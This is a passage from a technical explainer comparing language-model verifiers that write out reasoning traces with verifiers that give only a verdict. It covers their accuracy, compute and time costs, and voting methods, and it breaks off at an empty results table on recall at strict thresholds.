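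Long training on one subject may also account for some of the twin's losses in physics and programming. Both verifiers trained only on mathematics, but the twin trained on about a hundred times as many solutions. When the researchers trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000, it improved on MATH-500 but got somewhat worse on tasks outside mathematics. The researchers also used the twin's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution, though Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this choice matters little.

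ThinkPRM used fewer labels than its twin, but the label count leaves out much of its training data. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model more than twice ThinkPRM's size, wrote the 1,000 training checks, about a million tokens in total. ThinkPRM therefore learned from roughly 130 tokens of reasoning per step label, while the twin learned only from a "+" or "−". A developer with few labels and access to a good reasoning model can still build a strong trace verifier, and no version of the twin did as well with so few labels.

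ThinkPRM also handled a kind of input it had not trained on. Its training solutions were all short and divided into steps, but when Khalifa and colleagues used it to choose among solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, whose long reasoning includes false starts and corrections, it again beat the other methods they tried. In its traces, it picked individual steps out of the long text and checked them. The small verdict-only verifier that Montgomery and colleagues built did worse when it received the solver's full reasoning, so writing a trace may help a verifier pick out what matters. But the two verifiers also differ in size and training, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

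### The same comparison before reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with Google's open Gemma models, which have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and no training in long reasoning. They trained the models as ordinary scoring verifiers, as verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, and as trace verifiers. In best-of-N, the immediate "Yes" or "No" did about as well as the ordinary score or slightly better, and the trace added substantially more. This suggests that the benefit comes from the written check and not from taking the score from a "Yes" or "No", two changes that are often made together.

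The paper's best-known figures overstate what the trace does. Best-of-N with the trace verifier raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 73% to 93.4%, but the 73% is the solver's accuracy with no verifier at all. The comparison with a verdict-only verifier gives much smaller differences. On four mathematics tests from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, verifiers that had trained only on grade-school problems got these results:

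| MMLU test | Solver alone | With verdict-only verifier | With trace verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The trace verifier's lead over the verdict-only verifier grows from 0.5 points on the easiest test to 3.5 on the hardest. The two hardest tests have only 100 questions each, so the leads there amount to three or four questions. The trace verifier also benefited from averaging 32 traces per solution, although on college mathematics even one trace could beat the verdict-only verifier. The trace made a larger difference on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, where the trace verifier needed about five solutions per problem to match the accuracy that the verdict-only verifier reached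 with 32.

The trace helped most on two word puzzles: joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and judged lists of five and six. On these puzzles, best-of-N with the trace verifier came close to what a perfect verifier would achieve. Both puzzles require many small operations in order, and the theory predicts that a trace helps most on such tasks. They also had ideal training data, because a program wrote error-free traces, which is rarely possible for ordinary mathematics.

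### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can turn the trace on or off while keeping the weights the same. Two groups have tested them as judges, which read a question and two responses and choose the better one.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. They showed the judge every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first response could not raise its score. The table gives accuracy with reasoning off and then on, and the last row weights the four categories equally.

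| Category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |
| Average | 52.0 → 62.0 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 79.1 → 89.7 |

Reasoning adds about 10 points on average at every model size, but the gain varies widely by task. Mathematics and code gained 19 to 21 points, while Safety, which mostly tests whether the judge prefers the right refusals, gained between 0 and 4. In ordinary chat, the 4B model was already right 95% of the time without reasoning. Even with reasoning on, the smallest model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on Chat Hard and Safety, partly because some of its outputs contained no usable verdict.

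Reasoning also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. In mathematics and code, the 4B judge was right only with reasoning on 16.6% of pairs and right only without it on 1.7%. In Safety, the figures were 6.2% and 2.7%, so the losses cancelled almost half of the gains.

Jayarao and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a fifth of the benchmark's items in 23 languages. Reasoning raised the 4B model's average from 75.6% to 84.5% and its score in the Reasoning category by 20 points.

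Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models on RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which has harder questions. The largest gains relative to the added computation were again in mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little and in some cases fell.

The two groups report very different increases in computation from switching on reasoning because they measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations, including those for reading the question and both responses. By that measure, reasoning took 1.8 times as much computation on average with the 1.7B and 4B models, and between 2.5 and 4.3 times as much in mathematics and code, where it helped most. *Reasoning Is Not Free* counts only generated tokens, and reasoning took about six times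 as many with the 4B and 8B models and 19 times as many with the 1.7B model. The results are closer if one counts only the output in Jayarao and colleagues' estimates for the 4B model, which raises the ratio to between 3.6 and 7.3, depending on the category.

Neither experiment tests a verifier that gives only a verdict. The 2026 researchers asked the judge for a short explanation even with reasoning off. Jayarao and colleagues' judge seems to have written one too, since they estimate that its output used far more computation than a verdict of a few tokens would need. Both experiments therefore compare a long trace with a short one, and the accuracy gap between a long trace and a bare verdict could be wider.

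They also measure preferences between two responses, not whether a single response is correct. A judge comparing two responses is right half the time by guessing, and it can use their disagreements to find what to check. A verifier with a single solution has no such hint and must also decide how good a solution has to be to pass. In mathematics and code, the better response is usually the correct one, so the benefit of reasoning there probably carries over to verification, but the figure of 10 points does not.

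### Which tasks gain

By reading individual cases, the 2026 researchers found three patterns that help explain the uneven gains.

Reasoning helped when the judge had to check something. One problem depended on how many times 7 divides 50 factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 in that range, and 49 counts twice, so the count is eight. One response missed the extra factor in 49. With reasoning off, the judge preferred that response because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning on, the judge counted the factors itself, got eight and chose the other response.

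Reasoning made no difference when the right choice was obvious from the text. In one example, two responses explained why Mars looks red, one with iron oxide and the other with copper oxide. The judge correctly chose iron oxide both with and without a trace, so the trace only added computation.

In other cases, reasoning introduced considerations that led the judge away from the right choice. One medical question had an answer option about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge chose the correct response with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it decided that the question was mainly about vibration, marked the correct response down for choosing a different option, and picked the wrong response. The researchers count this as an irrelevant consideration, but it could equally be a gap in the model's medical knowledge, since more reasoning gives a model more chances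 to act on a false belief.

Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM had marked a step as incorrect, it became more likely to mark later steps as incorrect even when they were sound. These later errors matter little for a verdict on the whole solution unless the first objection was mistaken, since a solution with one incorrect step is already wrong.

These cases suggest that a trace mainly gives a verifier more computation, and that it can't supply facts the model doesn't have. Results from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, fit this explanation. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much a verifier improves on the solver by filtering its answers:

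verifier gain = precision − the solver's accuracy

In the ten cable-bill solutions from the first section, the solver was right 40% of the time and the verifier's precision was 60%, so the gain would be 20 points. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy a list of conditions. Gains were smaller on common knowledge, social science and specialised science. A completed Sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, while checking a historical fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question. All their verifiers wrote traces, so the experiment shows where written checking works but doesn't measure how much worse a bare verdict would have been.

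Safety judgements differ from other tasks because they often lack a clear standard. Jayarao and colleagues wrote short sets of criteria for different kinds of request, such as whether a refusal is clear and whether it repeats harmful details. With reasoning off, adding these criteria raised the 4B judge's accuracy on Safety from 84.2% to 95.3%. Reasoning without the criteria reached 87.7%. The 1.7B judge gained even more from the criteria, but the smallest judge did slightly worse with them. The criteria hardly helped in mathematics and code.

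A reference answer can similarly replace part of the trace. With reasoning off, the 4B judge's accuracy in mathematics and code rose from 77.1% to 85.7% when the researchers gave it a response by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare with. This gain was a little under half of the gain from reasoning. The judge had less to work out because a stronger model had already done some of the work.

### How the problem and the solver matter

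The written check seems to help more on harder problems, up to a point. Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM with its twin at different levels of difficulty. They used the official levels for the MATH problems and grouped the physics questions by how often a solver got them right in 32 attempts. ThinkPRM improved on the twin mainly at levels 3 to 5 of the five MATH levels and in the hardest three of the four physics groups. There is little to gain on easy problems, because most of the sampled solutions are already correct and the twin recognises them too.

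On very hard problems, the verifier may not be able to follow the solution. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy rises steadily with its problem-solving ability only on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, weaker verifiers did about as well as stronger ones. When the solver was strong, OpenAI's GPT-4o was no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest and hardest problems, because neither improved the results much. If a trace works by making a verifier more capable, its benefit should also be largest on problems of medium difficulty. This is an inference from their results, which they did not test, since all their verifiers wrote traces.

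A verifier can make up for much of a solver's weakness, because weak solvers' errors are easier to catch than strong solvers'. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, filtering with a verifier closed about three quarters of the performance gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B.

A verifier also has more trouble with solutions that resemble its own. Lu and colleagues had models check their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Checking across families gave the largest gains and self-checking the smallest. To test whether similarity was the reason, they measured how alike the verifier's and solver's solutions to the same problems were, and found that the verifier accepted wrong answers more often when the solutions were more alike.

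This especially affects reasoning-distilled models. The DeepSeek-R1 models that Lu and colleagues tested were all distillations, and 73% of their solutions already contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", compared with 96% for Qwen3 and 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that has checked its work while solving gains little from checking it again afterwards. It may also make the same mistake both times. They found that training for reasoning made Qwen models better at verifying other families' solutions but more likely to accept their own wrong ones. A reasoning model is therefore better suited to checking another family's solver than to checking itself, however long its trace is.

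### Whether the gap narrows as models improve

If stronger models can judge more in a single pass, the advantage of a trace should shrink as models improve. The two Qwen3 experiments had different results on this question. The table's last column is the share of wrong verdicts that reasoning removed, after subtracting the ones it introduced.

| Experiment | Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Gain in points | Errors removed |
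| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayarao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.0% | 62.0% | 10.1 | 21% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6% | 77.9% | 10.3 | 32% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 89.7% | 10.6 | 51% |
| *Reasoning Is Not Free* | Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 28% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 25% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 32% |

The 2026 researchers conclude that larger models have less headroom, meaning the accuracy one could add by always using whichever mode is right when the two disagree. Larger models are right more often without reasoning, which leaves fewer such cases. The overall gain also fell between the 1.7B and 4B models but rose slightly at 8B, and in Jayarao and colleagues' results it did not shrink at all.

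In both experiments, reasoning corrected at least as large a share of the largest model's errors as of the smallest model's. The gain in points can therefore fall because easy test items leave fewer errors to correct, even if reasoning still corrects the same share of them. The share of errors corrected is the more useful measure for someone who wants to catch the last few errors.

The Qwen3 models in these experiments differ mostly in size, so the experiments don't test the effect of better training. Newer models may be able to do more of their reasoning in a single pass, without writing it down. If so, verdict-only verifiers built on them would catch some errors that 2025 models could catch only by writing out a check, and the accuracy gap between the two methods would narrow on a fixed set of problems.

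In practice, though, the problems and the solvers change too. Developers use new verifiers to check new solvers' solutions, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the mistakes those solvers still make will be harder to find. A model can also still do only so much in sequence in one pass, however well it has learned to use that pass. The largest model in any of these same-model comparisons has 14 billion parameters, so how much a trace adds for the strongest models of late 2026 remains unknown.

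## What the trace costs in compute and time

A trace verifier writes thousands of tokens about every solution it checks, while a verdict-only verifier only has to read the solution. The compute used for a check could instead produce another solution. A fair comparison therefore gives both systems the same total compute, so the trace verifier chooses from fewer solutions but checks each one more thoroughly.

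### Why reading is fast and writing is slow

A language model handles text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache. In decoding, it writes one token at a time, reusing the cached results. A verdict-only verifier needs only prefill, while a trace verifier also needs thousands of decoding steps.

Prefill and decoding have different bottlenecks, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. During prefill, the chip loads the model's weights from memory and applies them to all the input tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decoding, it loads the same weights again for each token, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip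 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 19 milliseconds and a text of 10,000 tokens takes more than three minutes. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation in decoding as in prefill.

A server can reduce this waste by decoding many texts together, since one load of the weights then serves all of them. In a case study in *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a chip decoding 64 texts at once did about 11 operations per byte loaded, but needed 74 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. With memory running at 80% of its top speed, the chip used 12% of its arithmetic capacity. Larger batches can make arithmetic the bottleneck, according to *SPAD* (2025), but every text also needs its own cache, and reading those caches remains slow at any batch size. The extra time for writing out a check should therefore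 be smaller on a busy server than on a lightly loaded one, but it should not disappear.

### Counting the operations

If a solver writes N solutions and a trace verifier checks each one M times, the system writes N(1 + M) long texts. With 32 solutions and two checks each, it writes 96 texts, 64 of which are checks.

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Montgomery and colleagues divide a model's FLOPs into three parts. Here d is the length of the hidden state, m the width of the larger inner layer in each block, L the number of layers and V the vocabulary size. The model reads T_in tokens and writes T_out.

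- **Layer projections** take L × (8d² + 4dm) for each token, whether the model reads it or writes it.
- **Attention**, in which each token looks back at earlier ones, takes 4dL × T_in(T_in + 1)/2 for reading and 4dL × (T_in × T_out + T_out(T_out − 1)/2) for writing.
- **The output head** takes 2dV × T_out. For a verdict-only verifier with a scoring head, V and T_out are both 1, so this part is negligible.

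The 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation has 64 layers, with d = 5,120 and m = 27,648. Its projections take about 50 billion FLOPs per token. Attention adds about 13 billion for a token with 10,000 tokens before it, and the output head adds 1.6 billion for each written token. By this count, writing a token takes barely more computation than reading one at the same position. The FLOP count depends on the number of tokens processed and the size of the model, but it doesn't include time spent waiting for memory.

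### What it costs to check 32 solutions

Montgomery and colleagues measured both FLOPs and time on the 2025 AIME. The 32-billion distillation was the solver. Their own 1.5-billion-parameter model was the verdict-only verifier, and Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters, was the trace verifier. The costs per problem were these, with the FLOPs for two traces doubled from the figure for one:

| Work on 32 solutions | FLOPs | Time on one H100 |
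| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Verdict-only check | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| One Heimdall trace per solution | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not reported |
| Two Heimdall traces per solution | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

The verdict-only check adds 2% to the FLOPs of generating a solution and about 0.1% to the time. Writing a trace takes about one and a half times as many FLOPs as generating the solution it checks, and about 76 times as many as the verdict-only check. Writing two traces per solution takes 57 minutes, more than 2,000 times as long as the verdict-only check, or about 1,000 times as long per trace.

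The gap is much wider in time than in FLOPs because the verdict-only verifier does all its work in prefill. Dividing the FLOPs by the seconds gives about 250 trillion operations per second for the verdict-only verifier and 18 trillion for Heimdall on the same kind of chip.

The timings for smaller numbers of solutions also fit this explanation. The solver took 273 seconds to write one solution and only 288 seconds to write four, because the chip could decode all four each time it loaded the weights. From eight solutions upwards, doubling the number of solutions nearly doubled the time, probably because the weights fill most of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory and leave room for only a few caches at once.

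More chips would shorten the time needed to process a large pool of solutions, but would do little to shorten the wait for a single checked answer. The verifier can't start until the solution is finished, and then it must write its trace one token at a time. With one solution and two traces, the whole process took 825 seconds, three times as long as the solution alone.

### How much of the gap comes from model size

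The factor of 76 overstates how much compute the trace adds, because Heimdall also has about 21 times as many parameters as the verdict-only verifier. FLOPs per token grow roughly in proportion to model size, so size accounts for a factor of about 21 and the trace for only about 3.6 (21 × 3.6 ≈ 76). The factor of 3.6 is mostly due to Heimdall processing more tokens per solution.

By the same arithmetic, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that writes traces as long as Heimdall's could check 32 solutions with about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 7% of the compute used to write them. A 32-billion-parameter verdict-only verifier would need about 8.7 × 10¹⁵, or 44%. Montgomery and colleagues tested neither, so their experiment compares a small model that gives a score with a large one that writes a trace. Heimdall's larger size probably also makes it more accurate. The experiment therefore can't show how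 removing only the trace would change accuracy or compute.

A verdict-only verifier also uses a lot of compute when it is larger than the solver. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter step scorer to check a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on MATH. Sampling 25 solutions took 45 trillion FLOPs per problem, and scoring them raised the total to 253 trillion. The scorer was still worth using, because five solutions with verifier-weighted votes gave 78.0% accuracy for 52 trillion FLOPs, while a plain vote over 25 solutions gave 76.5% for 45 trillion.

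If developers attach the scoring head to the solver itself, no second model has to process the solution. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes such a head, which works on the hidden states the solver computed while writing.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a system can use up to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on one AIME problem. Based on measured compute, writing one solution takes about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, a verdict-only check adds 0.1 × 10¹⁴, and each Heimdall trace adds 9.7 × 10¹⁴. The table below lists how many solutions fit within that limit. The two rows marked as estimates use the size adjustment above.

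| Checking method | Solutions within the budget |
| --- | --- |
| None (self-consistency) | 32 |
| Verdict only, 1.5B verifier | 31 |
| One trace each, 1.5B verifier (estimate) | 29 |
| Verdict only, 32B verifier (estimate) | 22 |
| One trace each, 32B verifier | 12 |
| Two traces each, 32B verifier | 7 |

The smaller pools matter most on hard problems, because a verifier can't select a correct solution that the solver never wrote. If the solver gets a problem right in 5% of its attempts, the chance that at least one solution is correct is 80% with 31 attempts, 46% with 12 and 30% with 7. But if the solver is right half the time, seven attempts include a correct one in more than 99% of cases, and the extra 24 add almost nothing to that chance.

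### Why the verdict-only verifier needs a vote

A verdict-only check takes little compute, but on its own it often doesn't improve the final answer. Montgomery and colleagues compared five ways of choosing an answer, four of them with 32 solutions per problem. Their tests included LiveBench Math, a collection of recent mathematics questions, and GPQA questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
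| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Self-consistency | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Best-of-32, which picks the highest-scored of 32 solutions, does worse than a plain vote (self-consistency) on all three mathematics tests. A single wrong solution with a very high score can decide the best-of-32 answer, but it counts for only one vote under self-consistency, which ignores the quality of each solution. As the number of solutions grew, best-of-N soon stopped improving and then declined. With large pools, it trailed far behind the vote for solvers of all four sizes tested, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

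The two methods at the bottom of the table combine scores with votes. Weighted self-consistency totals the scores behind each answer. Pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin introduced with Heimdall, averages them instead and subtracts a penalty from answers with few supporters:

value of answer a = average score of a − α × ln N / (n_a + 1)

Here n_a is the number of solutions that reach answer a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Only the average score matters when α is zero, and the method becomes self-consistency when α is very large. Montgomery and colleagues chose α = 0.5 using held-out problems.

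The cable-bill problem from the first section shows the effect. Four of the ten solutions reached the correct $34 with an average score of 0.695, five reached $42 with an average of 0.436, and one reached $30. Suppose the verifier had mistakenly given the $30 solution 0.99 instead of 0.05. Best-of-10 would then return $30, and so would a comparison of average scores. With α at 0.5, the penalty is 0.58 for $30 and 0.23 for $34, which lowers their scores to 0.41 and 0.46 respectively and restores the correct answer. Weighted self-consistency also still picks $34, because $30 has only one score.

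On the 2025 AIME, voting alone gained 14.7 points over a single attempt, and pessimistic verification gained 17.2. The 2.5 points added by the verifier amount to less than one extra problem solved on average, because the exam has only 30 problems. The reported margins of error cover variation from resampling solutions but not from choosing different problems. The better evidence is that both combined methods beat plain voting on all four tests, which contain 596 questions in total. Verification adds about 2% to the compute, so even a small gain is worthwhile.

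Both methods need final answers that a program can compare. Two valid proofs of the same theorem may have little text in common, and Shi and Jin note that grouping proofs is not straightforward. Without groups, voting can't offset a verdict-only verifier's confident mistakes.

### When traces overtake verdicts

Heimdall also used pessimistic verification in these experiments, so both verifiers benefited from the vote. The verdict-only system was more accurate on the 2025 AIME by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The smaller budget covers about seven solutions with a verdict-only check, three with one trace each, or one with two traces.

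With two traces per solution, its best setting, Heimdall outperformed the verdict-only system above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 22.5 minutes on an H100. That many FLOPs covers roughly 34 solutions with a score each, or 8 with two traces each. With one trace per solution, Heimdall never overtook the verdict-only system in tests with up to 128 solutions.

The paper's largest reported advantage for verdict-only checking, 15.3 points at a budget of 13.8 minutes, should be read with caution because Heimdall has only one solution to check at that budget. According to the timings, 13.8 minutes is just enough for the solver to write one solution and for Heimdall to check it twice. With no alternative to choose from, the system is no more accurate than the solver's single attempt. At 15.7 minutes, enough for the solver to write four solutions and for Heimdall to check each one twice, the advantage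 was 2.8 points.

Traces become worthwhile at larger budgets because voting stops improving. Once a wrong answer is more common than the right one, more samples only confirm the wrong majority. In Shi and Jin's tests with the same solver and exam, majority voting levelled off at 70%, while Heimdall reached 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 traces for each. Four of the 30 problems had only one correct solution among the 256, and Heimdall identified it for one of them, which a plain vote would almost never do.

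That result takes a great deal of compute. Based on the compute use Montgomery and colleagues measured, 256 solutions with 64 traces each would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per problem, 800 times the compute needed to write 32 solutions. This would take roughly ten days on one H100.

Shi and Jin also report a good result at a moderate budget, where 16 times the compute raised accuracy from 54.2% to 70.0%. This looks better for traces than the later comparison, but the two budgets don't match exactly. Shi and Jin count every response equally when they look for the best mix of solutions and traces, although by the later measurements a trace takes about as much compute as one and a half solutions. Montgomery and colleagues also limited solutions to 16,000 tokens, and their solver's single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower, at 51.9%.

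More traces per solution don't always help. If a verifier accepts a particular wrong solution in 60% of its traces, a majority of nine independent traces will accept it 73% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a similar problem when several language models act as judges. Adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

### How traces compare with self-consistency

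Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a trace verifier is worth using at all when the same compute could go into a larger vote. They used one model as both solver and verifier, and measured the cost as

C = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of traces per solution, and λ is the length of a trace relative to a solution. They set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, not from measured lengths, so the costs are approximate.

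The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, after training it to write checks like those of GPT-4o. With 32 traces per solution, the verifier matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But at λ = 2, each trace took twice the compute of a solution, so a solution and its 32 traces took as much compute as 65 solutions. At equal compute, self-consistency was more accurate at smaller budgets. The verifier needed 8 times the compute to match self-consistency's accuracy, and 128 times the compute to do 3.8% better than self-consistency's best result.

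The result was similar for other models, although the size of the penalty varied a great deal:

| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute needed to match self-consistency | Best reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16 times | accuracy almost doubled at 256 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
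| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted only | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, prompted only | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |

The "up to 8×" in the paper's summary comes from the first row, but Qwen needed 64×. QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model, had the best ratios, although a 2.5% gain on a 30-problem exam is again less than one problem.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between solutions and verification traces. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of traces per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split would therefore use about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many traces for each. Shi and Jin reached a similar conclusion for Heimdall, because correct answers to hard problems are rare and the solver has to find one before the verifier can select it.

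ThinkPRM did better in the same kind of test. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with self-consistency at equal FLOPs on MATH-500 and the GPQA physics questions. The two methods were about level at small budgets, and ThinkPRM was clearly ahead at larger ones. The researchers present this as agreeing with Singhi and colleagues, who also found that traces help at larger budgets, but ThinkPRM did not trail self-consistency over any long range of budgets.

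### Why the crossover moves

The three comparisons differ in several ways that affect the result:

| | Heimdall | Llama-3.1-8B | ThinkPRM-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | The same Llama model | Qwen-2.5-14B (mathematics), Qwen-2.5-32B (physics) |
| Length of a trace | About 1.5 times the cost of a solution | Up to 2,048 tokens, twice the limit for a solution | Mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
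| How the system picks an answer | Average score with penalty | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
| Compared with | Votes combined with a verdict-only verifier | Votes alone | Votes alone |

Much of the difference between Llama and ThinkPRM probably comes from how the final answer was picked. Singhi and colleagues used plain best-of-N, which ignores how many solutions agree. Khalifa and colleagues also call their method best-of-N, but in this test they used weighted voting, so ThinkPRM had the benefit of the vote and only had to improve on it. Under plain best-of-N, a single trace that scores a wrong solution too highly can decide the answer, and averaging many traces reduces that risk. Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 traces per solution for good results in most cases. ThinkPRM used one trace by default, and averaging more than four gave little further benefit on MATH-500.

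Better verifiers also need fewer traces. When trained to verify, Llama-3.1-8B needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute to reach the same accuracy as with prompting alone. ThinkPRM and Heimdall may have needed only a few traces because both started from models that already wrote long reasoning.

Heimdall's traces are long, but so are the solutions it checks, and the ratio between the two lengths determines how many solutions the system forgoes to write traces. A 3,000-token trace is a small addition to a 10,000-token solution but a large one to a 500-token solution. Traces therefore take relatively less compute when the solver is reasoning-distilled, even though each trace takes more in absolute terms.

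How much a verifier can improve on a majority vote also depends on the solver and the task. If the most common answer is usually right, the verifier has few errors to correct. On MATH, traces helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30% over self-consistency. The near doubling on the 2024 AIME came from a small solver taking an exam far above its level, where the most common answer is often wrong.

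The comparison between traces and bare verdicts depends most on the choice of baseline. Self-consistency is the weaker baseline, because a small verdict-only verifier can improve on it with almost no extra compute. Khalifa and colleagues left ThinkPRM's verdict-only counterpart out of their equal-compute test, so they showed that ThinkPRM can beat self-consistency, but not that it beats a vote weighted by the counterpart's scores. Only Montgomery and colleagues made that kind of comparison, and their verifiers differed greatly in size. Their threshold of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs applies to one 2025 solver on one exam, and a smaller trace verifier of similar accuracy would lower it.

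A verifier can also beat the vote simply because it is better at solving the problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) describes a strong verifier that beat the vote on questions about videos but did hardly better than when it answered the questions itself. Before running verification, the paper recommends using labelled examples to measure the accuracy of the vote over existing solutions and the verifier's accuracy when it answers without seeing them. Both measurements take little compute, since the solutions already exist and the verifier needs only one extra pass to answer. If the verifier can't beat the vote even when it chooses among the solutions, the developer should skip the selection step and use either the vote or the verifier's own answers, whichever scored higher.

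## What the trace does to confidence scores and strict thresholds

A "correct" or "incorrect" verdict is enough to grade one answer, but other uses of a verifier need a graded score. Best-of-N needs scores to rank the candidates, and a filter needs them so that its operator can raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Both uses depend on the order of items near the top of the scale, where a few wrong items with very high scores can cause most of the failures. A trace can make verdicts more accurate on average and still make the highest scores less reliable.

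### Why a written check leads to a nearly certain verdict

A trace verifier's score is the probability of the verdict token after the trace, which usually already contains a conclusion. Once the model has written that the sixth step is wrong, "No" is almost the only word that fits, so its probability mostly reflects the trace's conclusion rather than how likely the objection was to be sound. Khalifa and colleagues list this as a limitation of verifiers like ThinkPRM, whose scores can cluster near 0 or 1. They attribute the clustering partly to reading the score from words such as "yes" and "no", which tend to have either very high or very low probabilities.

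The model's uncertainty has not disappeared. It now lies in which trace the model happens to write:

p(Yes | problem, solution) = Σ (over traces v) p(v | problem, solution) × p(Yes | problem, solution, v)

Suppose a model accepts a solution in 60% of its traces, with a score of 0.98, and rejects it in the other 40%, with a score of 0.02. The average score is about 0.60, but a user who samples one trace gets either 0.98 or 0.02.

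If the trace made scores more extreme without changing their order, the operator could move the threshold, for example from 0.9 to 0.999, and accept the same items. Recall at a fixed false positive rate falls only if the order changes and some wrong items rise above right ones.

A calibrated verifier is right about 80% of the time when its score is 0.8. Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) did this for a verifier that scores an answer by the share of its checked claims that pass. It used Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to labelled examples, and cut the average gap between score and accuracy from 11.1 points to 6.0. Platt scaling rescales the scores but keeps their order, so it cannot improve recall at a strict threshold.

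### Recall when false alarms are capped

The on-off comparison by Chegini and colleagues at Apple shows how reasoning affects results at strict thresholds. Their safety task used nine test sets of user prompts and model responses, and their hallucination task used six test sets of answers that had to be faithful to a source document. A positive here is a bad item, so a false positive is a harmless text or a faithful answer that the model flags. This reverses the convention in the cable-bill example.

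The study covers three fine-tuned models, five ordinary models and three reasoning models. The table gives averages for some of them, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
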